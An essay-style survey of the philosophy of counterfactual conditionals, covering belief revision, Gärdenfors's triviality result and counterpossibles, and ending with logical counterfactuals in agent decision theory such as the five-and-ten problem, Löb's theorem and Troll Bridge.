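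Marta and Felix agree about every actual fact and about the rule, and neither has made a mistake in logic. *Suppositional Reasoning in Scientific Explanations* (2005) treats the choice between such revisions as a decision problem, in which one should choose the revision that best fits one's epistemic goals, meaning one's goals as an inquirer. Marta and Felix could have different goals.

### Supposing something is not learning it

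One difficulty with using belief revision for counterfactuals is that the two can give different answers. Suppose a detective investigating the murder of a duchess has narrowed the suspects to the butler and the gardener. He then finds convincing evidence that the butler did it alone. If he learned that the butler was innocent, he would still believe that someone had killed her and would probably reopen the investigation. But he doesn't think someone else would have killed her if the butler hadn't, since she might then still be alive.

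Veltman uses this case to argue that we don't correct our beliefs when we make a counterfactual assumption. Lindström and Rabinowicz similarly distinguish the two sentences about Oswald. They think the Ramsey test is plausible for the one with "did" but inappropriate for the one with "would have".

A defender of the revision view can answer that supposing and learning are two kinds of revision. When the detective learns that the butler is innocent, he keeps his belief that the death occurred, because his evidence for it doesn't depend on who was responsible. When he supposes counterfactually that the butler did not do it, he gives up that belief, because the butler caused the death. Veltman's theory gives the right result here, so the case doesn't defeat the revision view. But the detective needs to know what caused what as well as what is evidence for what, and the Ramsey test gives him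 no way to find out.

### Acceptance without truth

Marta and Felix agree about the castle but accept opposite conditionals, which raises the question of what fact could make either of them right. Levi answers that such conditionals have no truth values, and that whether a person should accept one depends on what else she believes.

Levi explains this by starting with possibility. He calls everything a person takes as settled her corpus, and it is her standard for what is seriously possible. If Marta has settled that the king is away, his being in the castle is not a serious possibility for her. When she says "it is possible that the king will return tonight", she expresses her attitude to his return without describing that attitude. The sentence "Marta regards his return as possible" does describe it and is true or false, but Levi thinks Marta's own statement is neither.

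Levi treats conditionals as judgements of serious possibility, made relative to a revised set of beliefs. When Marta says that the king would be in the castle if the flag were up, she expresses the fact that his absence is not a serious possibility relative to her beliefs once she has revised them to include that the flag is up. A relativist would say that the conditional is true for Marta and false for Felix, but Levi thinks it isn't the kind of thing that can be true for anyone. So he rejects the relativity of truth, even though he thinks people evaluate conditionals entirely from within their own beliefs.

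### Gärdenfors's triviality result

In 1986 Gärdenfors published a result that Levi took as support for this position. It shows that the Ramsey test conflicts with three plausible conditions on belief revision, provided that conditionals are themselves beliefs:

- Success: after revising by a sentence, you believe it.
- Consistency: if your beliefs are consistent and so is the new sentence, your revised beliefs are consistent.
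- Preservation: if the new sentence is consistent with your beliefs, you keep all of them.

Lindström and Rabinowicz illustrate the proof with the weather in two Swedish cities. An agent begins with no opinion about either. Compare three states she could reach: in Rain she has learned only that it is raining in Uppsala, in Snow only that it is snowing in Lund, and in Both she has learned both. Let "not both" be the sentence that at least one of these reports is false.

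1. "Not both" is consistent with her beliefs in Rain. By Preservation, if she revised them by it, she would still believe that it is raining in Uppsala. So by the Ramsey test, Rain contains the conditional "if not both, it is raining in Uppsala".
2. For the same reason, Snow contains "if not both, it is snowing in Lund".
3. Both contains everything in Rain and everything in Snow, so it contains both conditionals. By the Ramsey test, if she revised Both by "not both", she would believe in the rain and in the snow.
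4. By Success, she would also believe "not both". Her beliefs would then be inconsistent, which violates Consistency.

One response is to reject Preservation. Lindström and Rabinowicz describe a district attorney who believes that a suspect is guilty and then finds evidence that makes his guilt less likely without disproving it. The evidence is consistent with everything she believed, but she should stop believing that he is guilty. Gärdenfors could answer that he means only beliefs held with certainty, and that under the standard rule for updating probabilities, a certainty survives any evidence that had some chance of turning up. Lindström and Rabinowicz doubt that certainties always survive such evidence. Someone who is certain that most swans are white, but has no idea how many swans there are, might reasonably lose that certainty after seeing many black swans in a row.

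This is a good objection to Preservation as a general principle, but the proof requires Preservation only for beliefs about the weather. If someone knows that it is raining in Uppsala and has no opinion about Lund, hearing that the two reports aren't both true gives her little reason to doubt that it is raining in Uppsala.

Others have changed the framework. Lindström and Rabinowicz (1992), in *Belief revision, epistemic conditionals and the Ramsey test*, allow several reasonable ways to revise the same beliefs, which they say can avoid the paradox. Rott and Cross proposed a notion of consequence that lets added premises cancel a conclusion, but Arlo-Costa (2007), in *Notes to The Logic of Conditionals*, points out that some such models still lead to triviality.

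Levi rejects the assumption that belief states contain conditionals. The belief state Both then contains the plain weather reports from Rain and Snow but need not contain the conditionals, so step 3 fails. This matches how people reason. Someone who learns about the snow as well as the rain should stop saying "If the reports aren't both true, it is raining in Uppsala," because she no longer knows which report to give up.

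Levi adds that the conflict also arises for "might". If I have no opinion about whether it is raining, I accept that it might not be. If I then learn that it is raining, I stop accepting this, although the rain was consistent with everything I believed about the weather. So if "it might not be raining" is one of my beliefs, Preservation fails even if we don't assume the Ramsey test.

However, the result does not prove that conditionals lack truth values, since one can keep the truth values and give up the Ramsey test. The proof also uses the same "if" throughout, although the agent leaves "not both" open in Rain and believes it is false in Both. Someone who has separate tests for indicatives and counterfactuals can therefore reject step 3 too. Gärdenfors worried that Levi's solution gives no conditions for accepting a conditional inside another conditional. Levi thinks that people exaggerate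 the importance of such nested conditionals, and he offers acceptance conditions for some of them.

### Being wrong, and disagreeing

The view that counterfactuals express only what follows from a person's revised beliefs still allows people to be wrong by their own standards, though it may seem to rule out both error and disagreement. If Felix is tired and says that the king would be in the castle, he has misapplied his own ranking. A person may also rely on a false belief. Suppose someone says that a match would have lit, and then discovers that it was damp. Levi can say that the speaker's belief that the match was dry was false in the ordinary way, and that the speaker should withdraw the conditional because it rested on that belief.

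If the speaker never discovers the damp, we still want to say that he was wrong. Levi's view lets us say so, because we know about the damp and reject the conditional given our own beliefs. Levi could add that the speaker would have withdrawn it if he had known what we know. But that is another counterfactual, and on Levi's view it has no truth value either. A realist can say more simply that the match would not have lit, whatever anyone believed.

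Veltman accounts for disagreement by treating a counterfactual as an invitation to perform a test. The speaker indicates that the consequent follows from the laws and facts she knows once she has made the assumption, and the hearer checks whether it follows from those he knows. If she knows about Jones's coin and he doesn't, he will reject her claim that Jones would have worn his hat if the weather had been fine. When they discuss it, he will learn about the coin and agree, so evidence will have settled a real disagreement.

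Veltman's theory doesn't require Levi's conclusion that counterfactuals are neither true nor false. If two people agree on the laws, as they do when they discuss a game of chess, a counterfactual expresses a definite proposition on Veltman's account. For example, "If White had moved the knight, Black would have lost" is true or false depending on the position on the board.

Marta and Felix are a harder case because they already agree about the rule and the facts. But we haven't said why they rank those beliefs differently. If Felix is imagining a passer-by with a rope, he and Marta are supposing different things, as if one were discussing Caesar's character and the other his weapons. If he thinks the staff sometimes raise the flag before the king arrives when the lights are out, they could settle the matter by asking the staff. In both cases, something other than a preference for one belief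 over another explains the difference.

If they agreed about all of that too, Levi's view would be more plausible, since there would be nothing left to investigate. The story of the three sisters is such a case if we know nothing about which of them gives way to Ann. But most people who hear it say that it might have been either Billie or Carol, and don't consult a ranking to choose between them.

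## Does anything follow from an impossible supposition?

Marta could suppose that King Ludwig's flag was up by giving up something else she believed. Giving up beliefs doesn't help with "if it were raining and not raining", which contradicts itself whatever else she believes. Other antecedents look consistent but conflict with truths that could not have been otherwise, such as those of mathematics. Dohrn quotes an early example from Goodman, "if triangles were squares". Philosophers call a counterfactual with either kind of antecedent a counterpossible, because its antecedent could not have been true.

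An impossible supposition is one that could not have been true, which is a stronger condition than being known to be false. We know that thinking has occurred, but the universe could have stayed lifeless forever. In *Counterpossibles*, Timothy Williamson therefore treats "if thinking had never occurred, science would have flourished" as an ordinary false counterfactual.

### Why the standard theory makes them all true

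On the closest-worlds account, a counterfactual is false only if its consequent fails at one of the closest worlds where its antecedent holds. If the antecedent is impossible, there are no such worlds, so the counterfactual is true, and so is the one with the opposite consequent. Stalnaker, who wanted exactly one world for each antecedent, reached the same result by adding an "absurd world" where everything is true. Vacuism is the view that all counterfactuals with impossible antecedents, called counterpossibles, are true.

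Williamson argues that this is more than a quirk of Stalnaker's and Lewis's theories:

1. Whether "if A, C" is true depends only on which possible worlds make A true, and on which of those also make C true.
2. If A is impossible, the answer to both questions is "none", whatever C says. So all counterpossibles have the same truth value.
3. "If A were the case, A would be the case" is true for every A, including impossible ones.
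4. So all counterpossibles are true.

Opponents usually reject step 1. They think that what goes on in impossible situations matters too.

### Hobbes and the sick children

The philosopher Thomas Hobbes tried to square the circle, which means constructing a square with the same area as a given circle, using only a ruler and compass. Mathematicians later proved that nobody can. Daniel Nolan used the case to compare two sentences:

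- If Hobbes had secretly squared the circle, sick children in the mountains of South America would have cared.
- If Hobbes had secretly squared the circle, sick children in the mountains of South America would not have cared.

The first seems false and the second true, because the children had no way of knowing what Hobbes was doing in his study and had more urgent worries. But according to vacuism, both are true.

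Some philosophers also need false counterpossibles for their theories. Nominalists, who think that numbers don't exist, still want to use mathematics to reach conclusions about physical things. One strategy is to ask what the physical world would be like if there were numbers and everything physical were just as it is. But many nominalists think that numbers could not have existed. If vacuism is right, every answer to their question is then true, even if it misdescribes the physical world, so they learn nothing by asking it.

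### What else could we compute?

The example of Hobbes relies on our intuitions about an odd sentence. Jenny (2018), in *Counterpossibles in Science*, looks for a case that doesn't, and finds one in the theory of computation. A problem is decidable if some mechanical procedure gives the right yes-or-no answer to every instance of it in a finite number of steps. Three problems are known not to be:

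- The validity problem is to tell which sentences of predicate logic, the standard logic of "all" and "some", are logically valid.
- The halting problem is to tell whether a computer will eventually stop when it is given a certain input.
- Arithmetical truth is the problem of telling which sentences of arithmetic are true.

In relative computability theory, mathematicians compare such problems by asking which of them we could solve if we could solve another. Alan Turing imagined a computer connected to an "oracle" that holds the correct answer to every instance of one problem. Given an oracle for validity, a computer can solve the halting problem. It translates "this program stops on this input" into a sentence that is valid exactly when the program stops, and looks the sentence up. But the same oracle doesn't enable it to decide which sentences of arithmetic are true. Mathematicians say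 that the halting problem is reducible to the validity problem and that arithmetical truth is not.

Textbooks often introduce reducibility with counterfactuals. On this approach, "if the validity problem were decidable, the halting problem would be too" is true, and "if the validity problem were decidable, arithmetical truth would be too" is false. Jenny argues that their antecedent is impossible, because algorithms are abstract objects that either exist necessarily or cannot exist. If so, vacuism makes both conditionals true. Every undecidable problem would then be reducible to every other, which would leave the theory of reducibility without a subject matter. Jenny thinks philosophers should be humble enough not to accept a theory of "if" that has this result.

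A vacuist can answer that the textbooks are worded loosely. Jenny considers seven ways to reinterpret their conditionals, one of which is to read them as meaning only "necessarily, if A then C". But a conditional of that kind stays true when we add to its antecedent, while the textbooks' conditionals can become false. For example, it is true that if the validity problem were decidable, the halting problem would be decidable and arithmetical truth still would not be. The sentence becomes false if we add "and arithmetical truth" after "the validity problem".

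Another reinterpretation is about machines that break the laws of physics. A "Zeus machine" takes a minute over its first step, half a minute over its second, and so on, so it completes infinitely many steps in two minutes. It could solve the validity problem by listing all the valid sentences. But it could also solve both problems in some pairs where neither is reducible to the other, so this reading gives the wrong answers.

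The vacuist does better by appealing to an oracle. The antecedent of "If we were given complete information about validity, we could work out the answers to the halting problem" is possible, and Jenny concedes that this reading always gives the right result. He objects that Hartley Rogers, who wrote an influential 1967 textbook, expected readers to understand reducibility before they had heard of oracle machines. Rogers even rejected one formal definition because it didn't match that prior understanding.

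This is evidence about how people learn the subject, but the theorems about oracle machines are true whatever "if" means. So the theory still has something to study if vacuism is true. But it's then puzzling how so many students got the right idea from sentences that, according to vacuism, don't distinguish reducible problems from irreducible ones.

### Proofs by contradiction

Williamson denies that vacuism makes counterpossibles uninformative. Suppose someone isn't sure whether Plato and Socrates were the same man, and a friend he trusts tells him that if they had been, 2 + 2 would have been 5. He can infer that they could not have been the same man. Vacuism doesn't make mathematics too easy either. It implies that if Fermat's Last Theorem were false, 2 + 2 would be 5, but Andrew Wiles could not have used this conditional to give a short proof of the theorem. A step in a proof has to be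 known as well as true, and nobody could have known this one without already knowing the theorem.

Williamson's best evidence comes from mathematics too. To prove there is no largest prime number, we suppose there is one and call it *p*. We then multiply all the whole numbers from 1 to *p*, which gives *p*!, and add 1.

1. If there were a largest prime *p*, then *p*! + 1 would be prime. Dividing it by any number from 2 to *p* leaves a remainder of 1, so none of the primes would divide it.
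2. If there were a largest prime *p*, then *p*! + 1 would not be prime, because it is larger than *p*.
3. So if there were a largest prime, *p*! + 1 would be both prime and not prime. That is absurd, so there is no largest prime.

All three steps contain counterpossibles, and all three seem true. The first two have opposite consequents, like the sentences about the sick children. Williamson argues that anyone who evaluates counterpossibles by considering situations where ordinary reasoning fails risks counting steps like these as false.

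*Williamson on Counterpossibles* (Berto, French and colleagues, 2017) offers two replies. First, "if there were a largest prime" may just announce an assumption, in which case the proof contains no real counterfactuals. Second, context determines what we hold fixed, as it does for Caesar in Korea. In a proof we hold the rest of arithmetic fixed, and the three steps are true. But if we were talking to someone who thinks the numbers come to an end, we might say that if there were a largest number, there would be a largest prime. In that context we would no longer hold fixed that we can always add 1.

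Berto and colleagues give the same answer about another of Nolan's examples. Someone asks you what 5 + 7 is, and you say 11. If 5 + 7 were 13, you would surely still have been wrong. Williamson objects that if 5 + 7 were 13, then 5 + 6 would be 12, and so on down until 0 would be 1. You gave 0 right answers, so you would have given 1, and your answer would have been right. They reply that this argument keeps the rules for subtracting 1 from both sides, and that we have no reason to keep them once we have supposed that addition works differently. I think this is a good reply, but it makes the truth of a counterpossible depend heavily on which parts of mathematics the speaker has chosen to keep.

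### Two names for Venus

Hesperus and Phosphorus are the same planet, Venus. If a rocket would have hit Hesperus had it continued on its course, it would have hit Phosphorus. In general, it shouldn't matter which name we use. Williamson argues in *Counterpossibles in Semantics and Metaphysics* that this is because counterfactuals are about things, not how we represent them. Beliefs are different, since someone can believe that Hesperus is bright without believing that Phosphorus is.

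Berto and colleagues think that the choice of name sometimes matters, although one can reject vacuism without agreeing. They accept that if Hesperus had not been Phosphorus, then Hesperus would not have been Phosphorus. They deny that Phosphorus would then not have been Phosphorus, even though the two claims differ only in one name for the same planet. Using two other names for the planet, they also say that modern astronomy would be badly mistaken if the Morning Star were not the Evening Star, but that if the Morning Star were not the Morning Star, the mistake would be in modern logic instead.

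Berto and colleagues still allow us to swap names when the antecedent is possible, as in the rocket case. Williamson finds it implausible that "if" should behave differently for possible and impossible antecedents, especially as people don't notice any change. Berto and colleagues can answer that the rule for "if" is the same in both cases and only the worlds it applies to differ.

### A rule of thumb that misfires

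Williamson still has to explain why it seems false that the sick children would have cared. He thinks we rely on a rule of thumb, which is to reject one of "if A, C" and "if A, not C" when we accept the other. We imagine Hobbes at his desk, see that the children would not have cared, and reject the claim that they would, without considering that squaring the circle is impossible. The rule works whenever the antecedent is possible, which it usually is, so we keep using it even when the antecedent is impossible.

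Williamson compares this with "every dolphin in Oxford has arms and legs". Logicians have learned to count that sentence as true, although most people want to say it is false. It would be false only if there were a dolphin in Oxford without arms and legs, and there are no dolphins in Oxford. Williamson thinks we should learn to treat counterpossibles the same way.

Psychologists have found that people treat two conditionals as inconsistent when they share an antecedent and have contradictory consequents. This shows that people follow the rule, which both sides can accept. They disagree about whether the rule fails when the antecedent is impossible.

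Berto and colleagues test the rule on a supposition that is openly contradictory:

| If it were raining and not raining, ... | How it seems |
|---|---|
| ... it would be raining | true |
| ... it would not be raining | true |
| ... it would be Tuesday | false |
| ... it would not be Tuesday | false |

Anyone who followed the rule would not accept both of the first two conditionals. Williamson uses the same kind of pair himself, and says that it shows the rule has exceptions on anyone's view and that we can sometimes override it by conscious reflection. The last two are harder for him, because under the rule we reject a conditional only after accepting its opposite, and here we accept neither.

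A vacuist could appeal to a broader habit that psychologists have also found. People tend to judge a conditional by supposing the antecedent and then judging the consequent. If we suppose that it is raining and not raining, we find no reason to think either that it is Tuesday or that it isn't, so we reject both conditionals. This explains all four judgements. But we evaluate ordinary counterfactuals the same way, so the vacuist needs a reason to think that the habit misleads us only when the antecedent is impossible. *Does Williamson's Suppositional Heuristic Have a Problem with Counterpossibles* (2026) describes Williamson's wider worry that if rules of thumb produce errors that feel as intuitive as truths, philosophers who rely on intuition are fitting their theories to bad data.

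### Worlds that obey no logic

The usual alternative to vacuism keeps the closest-worlds account and adds impossible worlds, which are ways that things could not have been. "If Hobbes had squared the circle, the children would have cared" is then false because the children don't care in the closest impossible worlds where he squares it.

Lewis and Stalnaker objected to worlds where contradictions are true. They argued that if "not P" is true at such a world, then P is not true there. So if P is also true there, then P both is and isn't true there, and we contradict ourselves by saying so. But many philosophers think of an impossible world as something like a set of sentences. We can say without contradiction that a set contains both "it is raining" and "it is not raining", just as we can say that a witness statement contains both.

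In Berto and colleagues' model, possible worlds follow the ordinary rules of logic. For example, "A and B" is true at a possible world only if both A and B are true there. At an impossible world, the model assigns a truth value to every sentence separately, so "A and B" can be true where A is false. They allow this because people can suppose of any law of logic that it fails. If every impossible world obeyed some law, that law would fail at no world, and everything would follow from supposing that it failed.

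The drawback is that we can no longer freely draw out the consequences of a supposition. Ordinarily, if C would be true under a supposition and D follows logically from C, then D would be true too. Since a contradiction entails everything, this principle implies that if 2 were both equal and not equal to 3, it would be both raining and not raining. Berto and colleagues therefore keep the principle only where the antecedent is possible. To do so, they assume that every possible world is closer to ours than any impossible one.

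That assumption is open to doubt, because a world just like ours except that Hobbes secretly squared the circle seems closer than one with no stars or planets. Berto and colleagues say that the assumption becomes more natural if we stop thinking about similarity and ask what would be true if A held and everything else stayed the same. If A is possible, we would expect the result to be possible too.

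Ranking impossible worlds by closeness is harder. Since they don't have to obey any logic, there is one where Hobbes squares the circle and the sick children care, and only the ranking can exclude it from the closest worlds. Berit Brogaard and Joe Salerno propose that a world is closer if fewer of its sentences conflict with the relevant background facts. If two worlds tie, the closer one preserves more of the inferences that speakers find obvious. Williamson replies that this is unlikely to give a useful ranking, especially when both worlds contain infinitely many sentences.

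Jenny avoids the problem for his own subject because mathematicians have classified undecidable problems by their difficulty. In each of his "worlds", certain problems are decidable, along with everything we could compute from them. In the nearest world where the validity problem is decidable, so is the halting problem, but arithmetical truth is not. None of these worlds contains a logical contradiction, and Jenny still counts a conditional as true by default when its antecedent is an outright contradiction. His ranking is as objective as the theorems behind it, but we have no similar theory for working out what else would have changed if Hobbes had squared the circle.

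### Changing the conventions

Alexander Kocurek and Ethan Jerzak suggest that we may not need impossible worlds. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they argue that when a counterpossible isn't true merely by default, its antecedent changes how we interpret some of its words, so that the antecedent describes something possible. They call such sentences counterconventionals.

Whales, for example, are mammals by nature, so presumably they could not have been fish. We can still evaluate "If whales were fish, some fish would breathe air" without imagining a different animal, by reading the supposition as a proposal to use "fish" for anything with fins that lives in the sea. Whales are fish on that convention, and they breathe air, so the sentence is true. "If whales were fish, no fish would breathe air" is false for the same reason.

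Suppositions about logic could work in the same way. Intuitionistic logic doesn't accept the law of excluded middle, the principle that every statement is either true or has a true negation. Brogaard and Salerno deny that the law would still hold without restriction if intuitionistic logic were correct. We could explain this by reading the antecedent as an instruction to interpret "or" and "not" as intuitionists do. The law isn't generally valid on that interpretation, so we don't need to posit a world where logic fails.

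The proposal also addresses the worry that the logic of counterfactuals has hardly any rules. If we take every supposition at face value, we can undermine almost any rule by supposing that it fails. The Encyclopedia reports that Kocurek and Jerzak's approach keeps a substantial logic.

This makes the framework part of what a counterpossible means, but it doesn't make truth relative. Once we know which convention the speaker has in mind, whether some fish breathe air under that convention depends on facts about whales.

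But we still have to know which convention that is. Jenny raised this problem for an earlier proposal, that these conditionals are about the word "decidable". The smallest change that makes the word apply to the validity problem would add only that problem. To explain why the word should also apply to the halting problem, we need to know that the halting problem is reducible to the validity problem, which is what we were supposed to learn from the conditional. A defender of Kocurek and Jerzak could say that "decidable" now means "decidable with an oracle for validity". That gives the right answers, but we chose this convention because we already understood reducibility.

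Barbara Vetter's *Counterpossibles (not only) for dispositionalists* takes another middle position, arguing that counterpossibles are true merely by default unless we read them as being about evidence. Ordinary counterfactuals can be read this way too. Suppose the FBI had narrowed the suspects in Kennedy's murder to Oswald and Jones. Its director could explain why she had questioned Jones by saying "if Oswald hadn't been the murderer, it would have been Jones". She means that Jones was the only other suspect, not that he was waiting to step in. Vetter's view fits the sentences about Venus quite well, since it took evidence to discover that the Morning Star was the Evening Star, but it fits Jenny's examples less well, because reducibility doesn't depend on anyone's evidence.

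### How scientists judge them

Biologists often describe the size of a population with equations in which it varies continuously, as if there could be two and a half rabbits. *The counterpossibles of science*, which criticises several attempts to draw conclusions about counterpossibles from scientific practice, mentions earlier work on how a population would behave if there were a continuous quantity of rabbits. Such a quantity seems impossible, but the equations still give definite answers.

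*Counterpossibles in Science* (2023), which has the same main title as Jenny's paper, reports an experiment in which 86 biologists answered questions about two counterfactual versions of a well-known biological model. The antecedents contained something that many philosophers would call metaphysically impossible, yet the biologists consistently distinguished between the two. This is evidence that philosophers aren't the only people who make such distinctions, which is consistent with Williamson's view. He expects people to accept some counterpossibles and reject others, and says that the rejections are mistakes.

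A better test would be to show people that an antecedent is impossible and ask them to judge again. If they withdrew their rejections, as they might after thinking about the dolphins, that would support Williamson. If they understood the proof about the circle and still insisted that the children would not have cared, he could say only that the rule of thumb is hard to give up, which he already expects. Vacuism would then need other support, and it would get some if every useful counterpossible in science could be replaced by a conditional with a possible antecedent, as Jenny's can be replaced by one about an oracle.

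His opponents need a ranking of impossible worlds that they can state in advance and that gives the right answers in cases they didn't use to construct it. Jenny's ranking meets that standard for computability. If nobody can find one for the Hobbes example, such sentences may have definite truth values only where we already have a theory of what depends on what.

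## How an agent can evaluate an action it can prove it will not take

Jenny could say what else we could compute if the validity problem were decidable, because mathematicians had already worked out which problems depend on which. A computer program that makes decisions may need a similar theory about itself. If the program is deterministic, its output for a given input is a mathematical fact, like the sum of 5 and 7. Suppose the program has a copy of its own code and works out that it will take the left path. If it then evaluates taking the right path, it is supposing that a calculation has a different result from its actual one. This kind of supposition is called a logical counterfactual.

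### Five dollars or ten

Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, illustrate the difficulty with a choice that should be easy. An agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and it cares only about money. It knows its own code and knows that it will get whichever bill it takes. Its code is as follows:

1. Spend a long time looking for a proof of some statement of the form "if I take 5 I get *x*, and if I take 10 I get *y*", where *x* and *y* can each be 0, 5 or 10.
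2. If you find a proof in which *x* is greater than *y*, take 5.
3. Otherwise, take 10.

If the agent searches for proofs for long enough, it takes the $5, even though it is designed to take the smaller bill only if it can prove that the smaller bill pays more.

Let S be the statement "if I take 5 I get 5, and if I take 10 I get 0", where "if" is the material conditional of ordinary logic. Suppose there is a proof of S. Then:

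1. The agent finds a proof in which *x* is greater than *y*, so it takes 5.
2. It gets 5, so the first half of S is true.
3. It doesn't take 10, so the second half of S is true as well, because a material conditional with a false antecedent is always true.

So if S is provable, S is true. The agent can prove this much about itself, because it has its own code. It doesn't yet follow that a proof of S exists. That follows from a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955, which applies to any standard system of logic that includes basic arithmetic:

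If the system can prove "if S is provable, then S is true", then the system can prove S.

The agent's logic meets the condition, so there is a proof of S. Given enough time, the agent finds it and takes the $5.

Löb's theorem implies that a system can prove "if this statement is provable, it is true" only for statements that it can prove anyway. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, points out that one special case is Kurt Gödel's result that a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency.

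The proof of the theorem uses a sentence about itself. Gödel showed how to construct a sentence L that is equivalent to "if L is provable, then S is true". Then:

1. Suppose L is provable. The system can then also prove that L is provable, because checking a proof is a mechanical task.
2. From L and the fact that L is provable, the system can derive S. So S is provable.
3. We are given that if S is provable, S is true. So S is true.
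4. Steps 1 to 3 show that if L is provable, then S is true. But that is equivalent to L, so we have just proved L.
5. Since L is provable, S is true. The system can carry out this whole argument itself, so it can prove S.

Demski and Garrabrant call the agent's proof of S a spurious proof. The agent turns down the $10 because it can prove that taking it pays nothing, and it can prove this only because it turns down the $10. The agent can't learn of its mistake from experience, because it never takes the $10. More thinking doesn't help either. Demski and Garrabrant call the same mistake a "spurious counterfactual" in agents that don't rely on proofs.

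The example is admittedly rigged a little, because the code responds to a proof only by taking the $5. A different agent could search for any proofs about what its actions pay, shortest first, and take the better action. It would take the $10 here, since it is very easy to prove that taking the $10 pays $10. But spurious proofs can be short too, and they don't get much longer when the environment becomes harder to predict, so in a complicated enough environment the agent would find a spurious proof first.

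A proof that makes its own conclusion true can also be useful. Levine describes FairBot, a program that plays the Prisoner's Dilemma. In this game, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. FairBot cooperates if and only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate. When two FairBots play each other, a proof that both cooperate would lead both to cooperate. Löb's theorem implies that such a proof exists, so they cooperate.

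A real program has to stop searching at some point. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) applies a version of the theorem to searches of limited length, and shows that a program similar to FairBot still cooperates with its copy if the limit is high enough. Levine lists finding the minimum sufficient limit as an open problem. An answer would also help us estimate how long an agent could search before it risked taking the $5.

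### Is it only the wrong "if"?

The argument for S relies on the material conditional. Leong objected to this in a discussion under *$1000 USD prize*, saying that the problem arises because people use the logical "if" in place of the counterfactual "if" so that they can reuse systems built for proofs. He thought that the limits of this approach were unsurprising and that almost any other design would avoid the problem.

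Jessica Taylor replied that evidential and causal decision theory, neither of which uses the material conditional, have trouble here too.

An evidential decision theorist evaluates taking the $10 by the probability of each result given that the agent takes it. The usual formula is:

P(result given action) = P(result and action) ÷ P(action)

If the agent is certain that it will take the $5, the probability that it takes the $10 is zero, and so is the probability that it takes the $10 and gets any particular result. The formula for conditional probability then gives 0 ÷ 0, which is undefined, so the agent has no expected value for taking the $10 to compare with $5.

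If an agent leaves a small chance that it will take an action, its expected payoff given that action is defined, but not necessarily sensible. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes an agent that takes the best action only if cosmic rays hit its circuits. Suppose the agent is choosing between $5 and $10, cosmic rays hit once in a billion choices, and an agent with damaged circuits goes on to lose $1,000. Given that it takes the $10, the agent should expect a net loss of $990, so it takes the $5. Its probabilities are accurate because only damaged agents take the $10. But taking the $10 doesn't cause the damage, and if undamaged agents refuse it only because of this calculation, the calculation makes its own probabilities accurate.

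A causal decision theorist gets the right answer in the five-and-ten problem by setting the action to "take 10", leaving everything before it unchanged, and working out that the agent gets $10. But if the world is deterministic, the theorist has to suppose a small break in the laws of nature, as Lewis did in his Nixon example. Taylor imagines a demon that watches for violations of physics and destroys the universe if it finds one. No violation occurs, so the demon should make no difference to anyone's choices. Yet an agent that supposes a break in the laws will conclude that the universe would end if it took the $10.

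This case is fanciful, but a simple bet causes the same trouble. Kment, in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, discusses an example from Arif Ahmed in which you are certain that determinism is true. Let D be the claim that the laws and the state of the universe yesterday guaranteed that you would keep your arm down now. You can raise your arm or keep it down, with these payoffs:

| | D is true | D is false |
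|---|---|---|
| Raise your arm | win $10 | lose $1 |
| Keep it down | win $1 | lose $10 |

Your choice has no effect on what happened yesterday or on the laws, so a causal theorist who holds both fixed says that raising your arm is $9 better whether D is true or false. But you know that if you raise your arm, D is false and you lose $1, while if you keep it down, D is true and you win $1. By raising an arm, the causal theorist therefore accepts a certain loss of $1 instead of a certain gain of $1.

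He could keep the laws and let the past differ instead. This gives the right answer about the bet, but Kment describes a variant in which this approach also leads to the certain loss. Schwarz discusses Gallow's attempt to keep both the laws and the initial conditions of the universe, but isn't convinced by it.

Kment thinks we should evaluate an action on the assumption that it is compatible with everything our decision doesn't affect. If we are certain that these facts determine what we do, we should reason like evidential theorists. If we are certain that they don't, we should reason like causal theorists, and if we are unsure, we should take a weighted average. This gives the right answer about the arm, but it doesn't help an agent that has proved it will take the $5. The agent's decision doesn't affect its code, so it would have to assume that taking the $10 is compatible with its code.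 That assumption has probability zero, so conditioning on it again requires dividing by zero.

After Taylor's reply, Leong accepted that the problem was broader than he had realised, but still thought it was hard only for systems with a particular weakness. He is right that the spurious proof of S depends on the material conditional. A system with a different "if" avoids that proof, but it still needs an account of what an agent should hold fixed when supposing something that conflicts with what it knows.

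### Acting against one's own predictions

Perhaps we should stop the agent from finding out what it will do. We could add a rule to the start of its code that makes it immediately take any action it proves it won't take. Researchers call this the chicken rule, after the game in which two drivers race towards each other until one swerves. If the agent's logic is consistent, it will never find such a proof, because it would then take the action and its logic would have led to a contradiction.

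The rule blocks the spurious proof of S. We can no longer show that a proof of S would lead the agent to take 5, because the agent might first find a proof that it won't take 10, and the rule would then make it take 10. To rule that out, the agent would have to prove that its own logic is consistent, which it can't do. So it can't prove "if S is provable, then S is true", and Löb's theorem doesn't apply.

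Another response to Löb's theorem is to use agents that weigh probabilities. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) does this for the related problem of when an agent will keep its properties over time. It studies agents that maximise expected utility, because the theorem was a serious obstacle for agents that had to prove their actions would meet some standard.

Demski's *Troll Bridge*, which credits its results to Sam Eisenstat, is a test that defeats both ideas together. An agent can cross a bridge or wade through a stream. Crossing safely is worth 10 and wading is worth 0. A troll will blow up the bridge if the agent crosses for a dumb reason, which is worth −10. The agent assigns probability zero to anything it can disprove, and follows these rules:

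1. If the probability that you cross is zero, cross.
2. If the probability that you don't cross is zero, don't cross.
3. Otherwise, do whatever has the higher expected utility. If there is a tie, don't cross.

The first two rules are a version of the chicken rule, and the troll counts only the first as a dumb reason to cross. If the agent's logic is consistent, it will never cross for that reason, so the bridge is safe. Now let T be the statement "if I cross, I get −10". The agent can reason as follows:

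1. Suppose that T is provable and that I cross.
2. Since T is provable, I expect −10 from crossing and 0 from wading. So I didn't cross because of the third rule.
3. I must have crossed because of the first rule. So the troll blows up the bridge and I get −10.
4. Therefore, if T is provable, T is true.

T is provable by Löb's theorem. The agent becomes certain that the bridge would blow up if it crossed, so it wades through the stream. It would do the same if being blown up meant losing only a millionth of a point. We could understand this choice if the agent had weighed the small risk that its logic is inconsistent against the reward, but it doesn't weigh that risk, because it has proved that the worst outcome would happen if it crossed.

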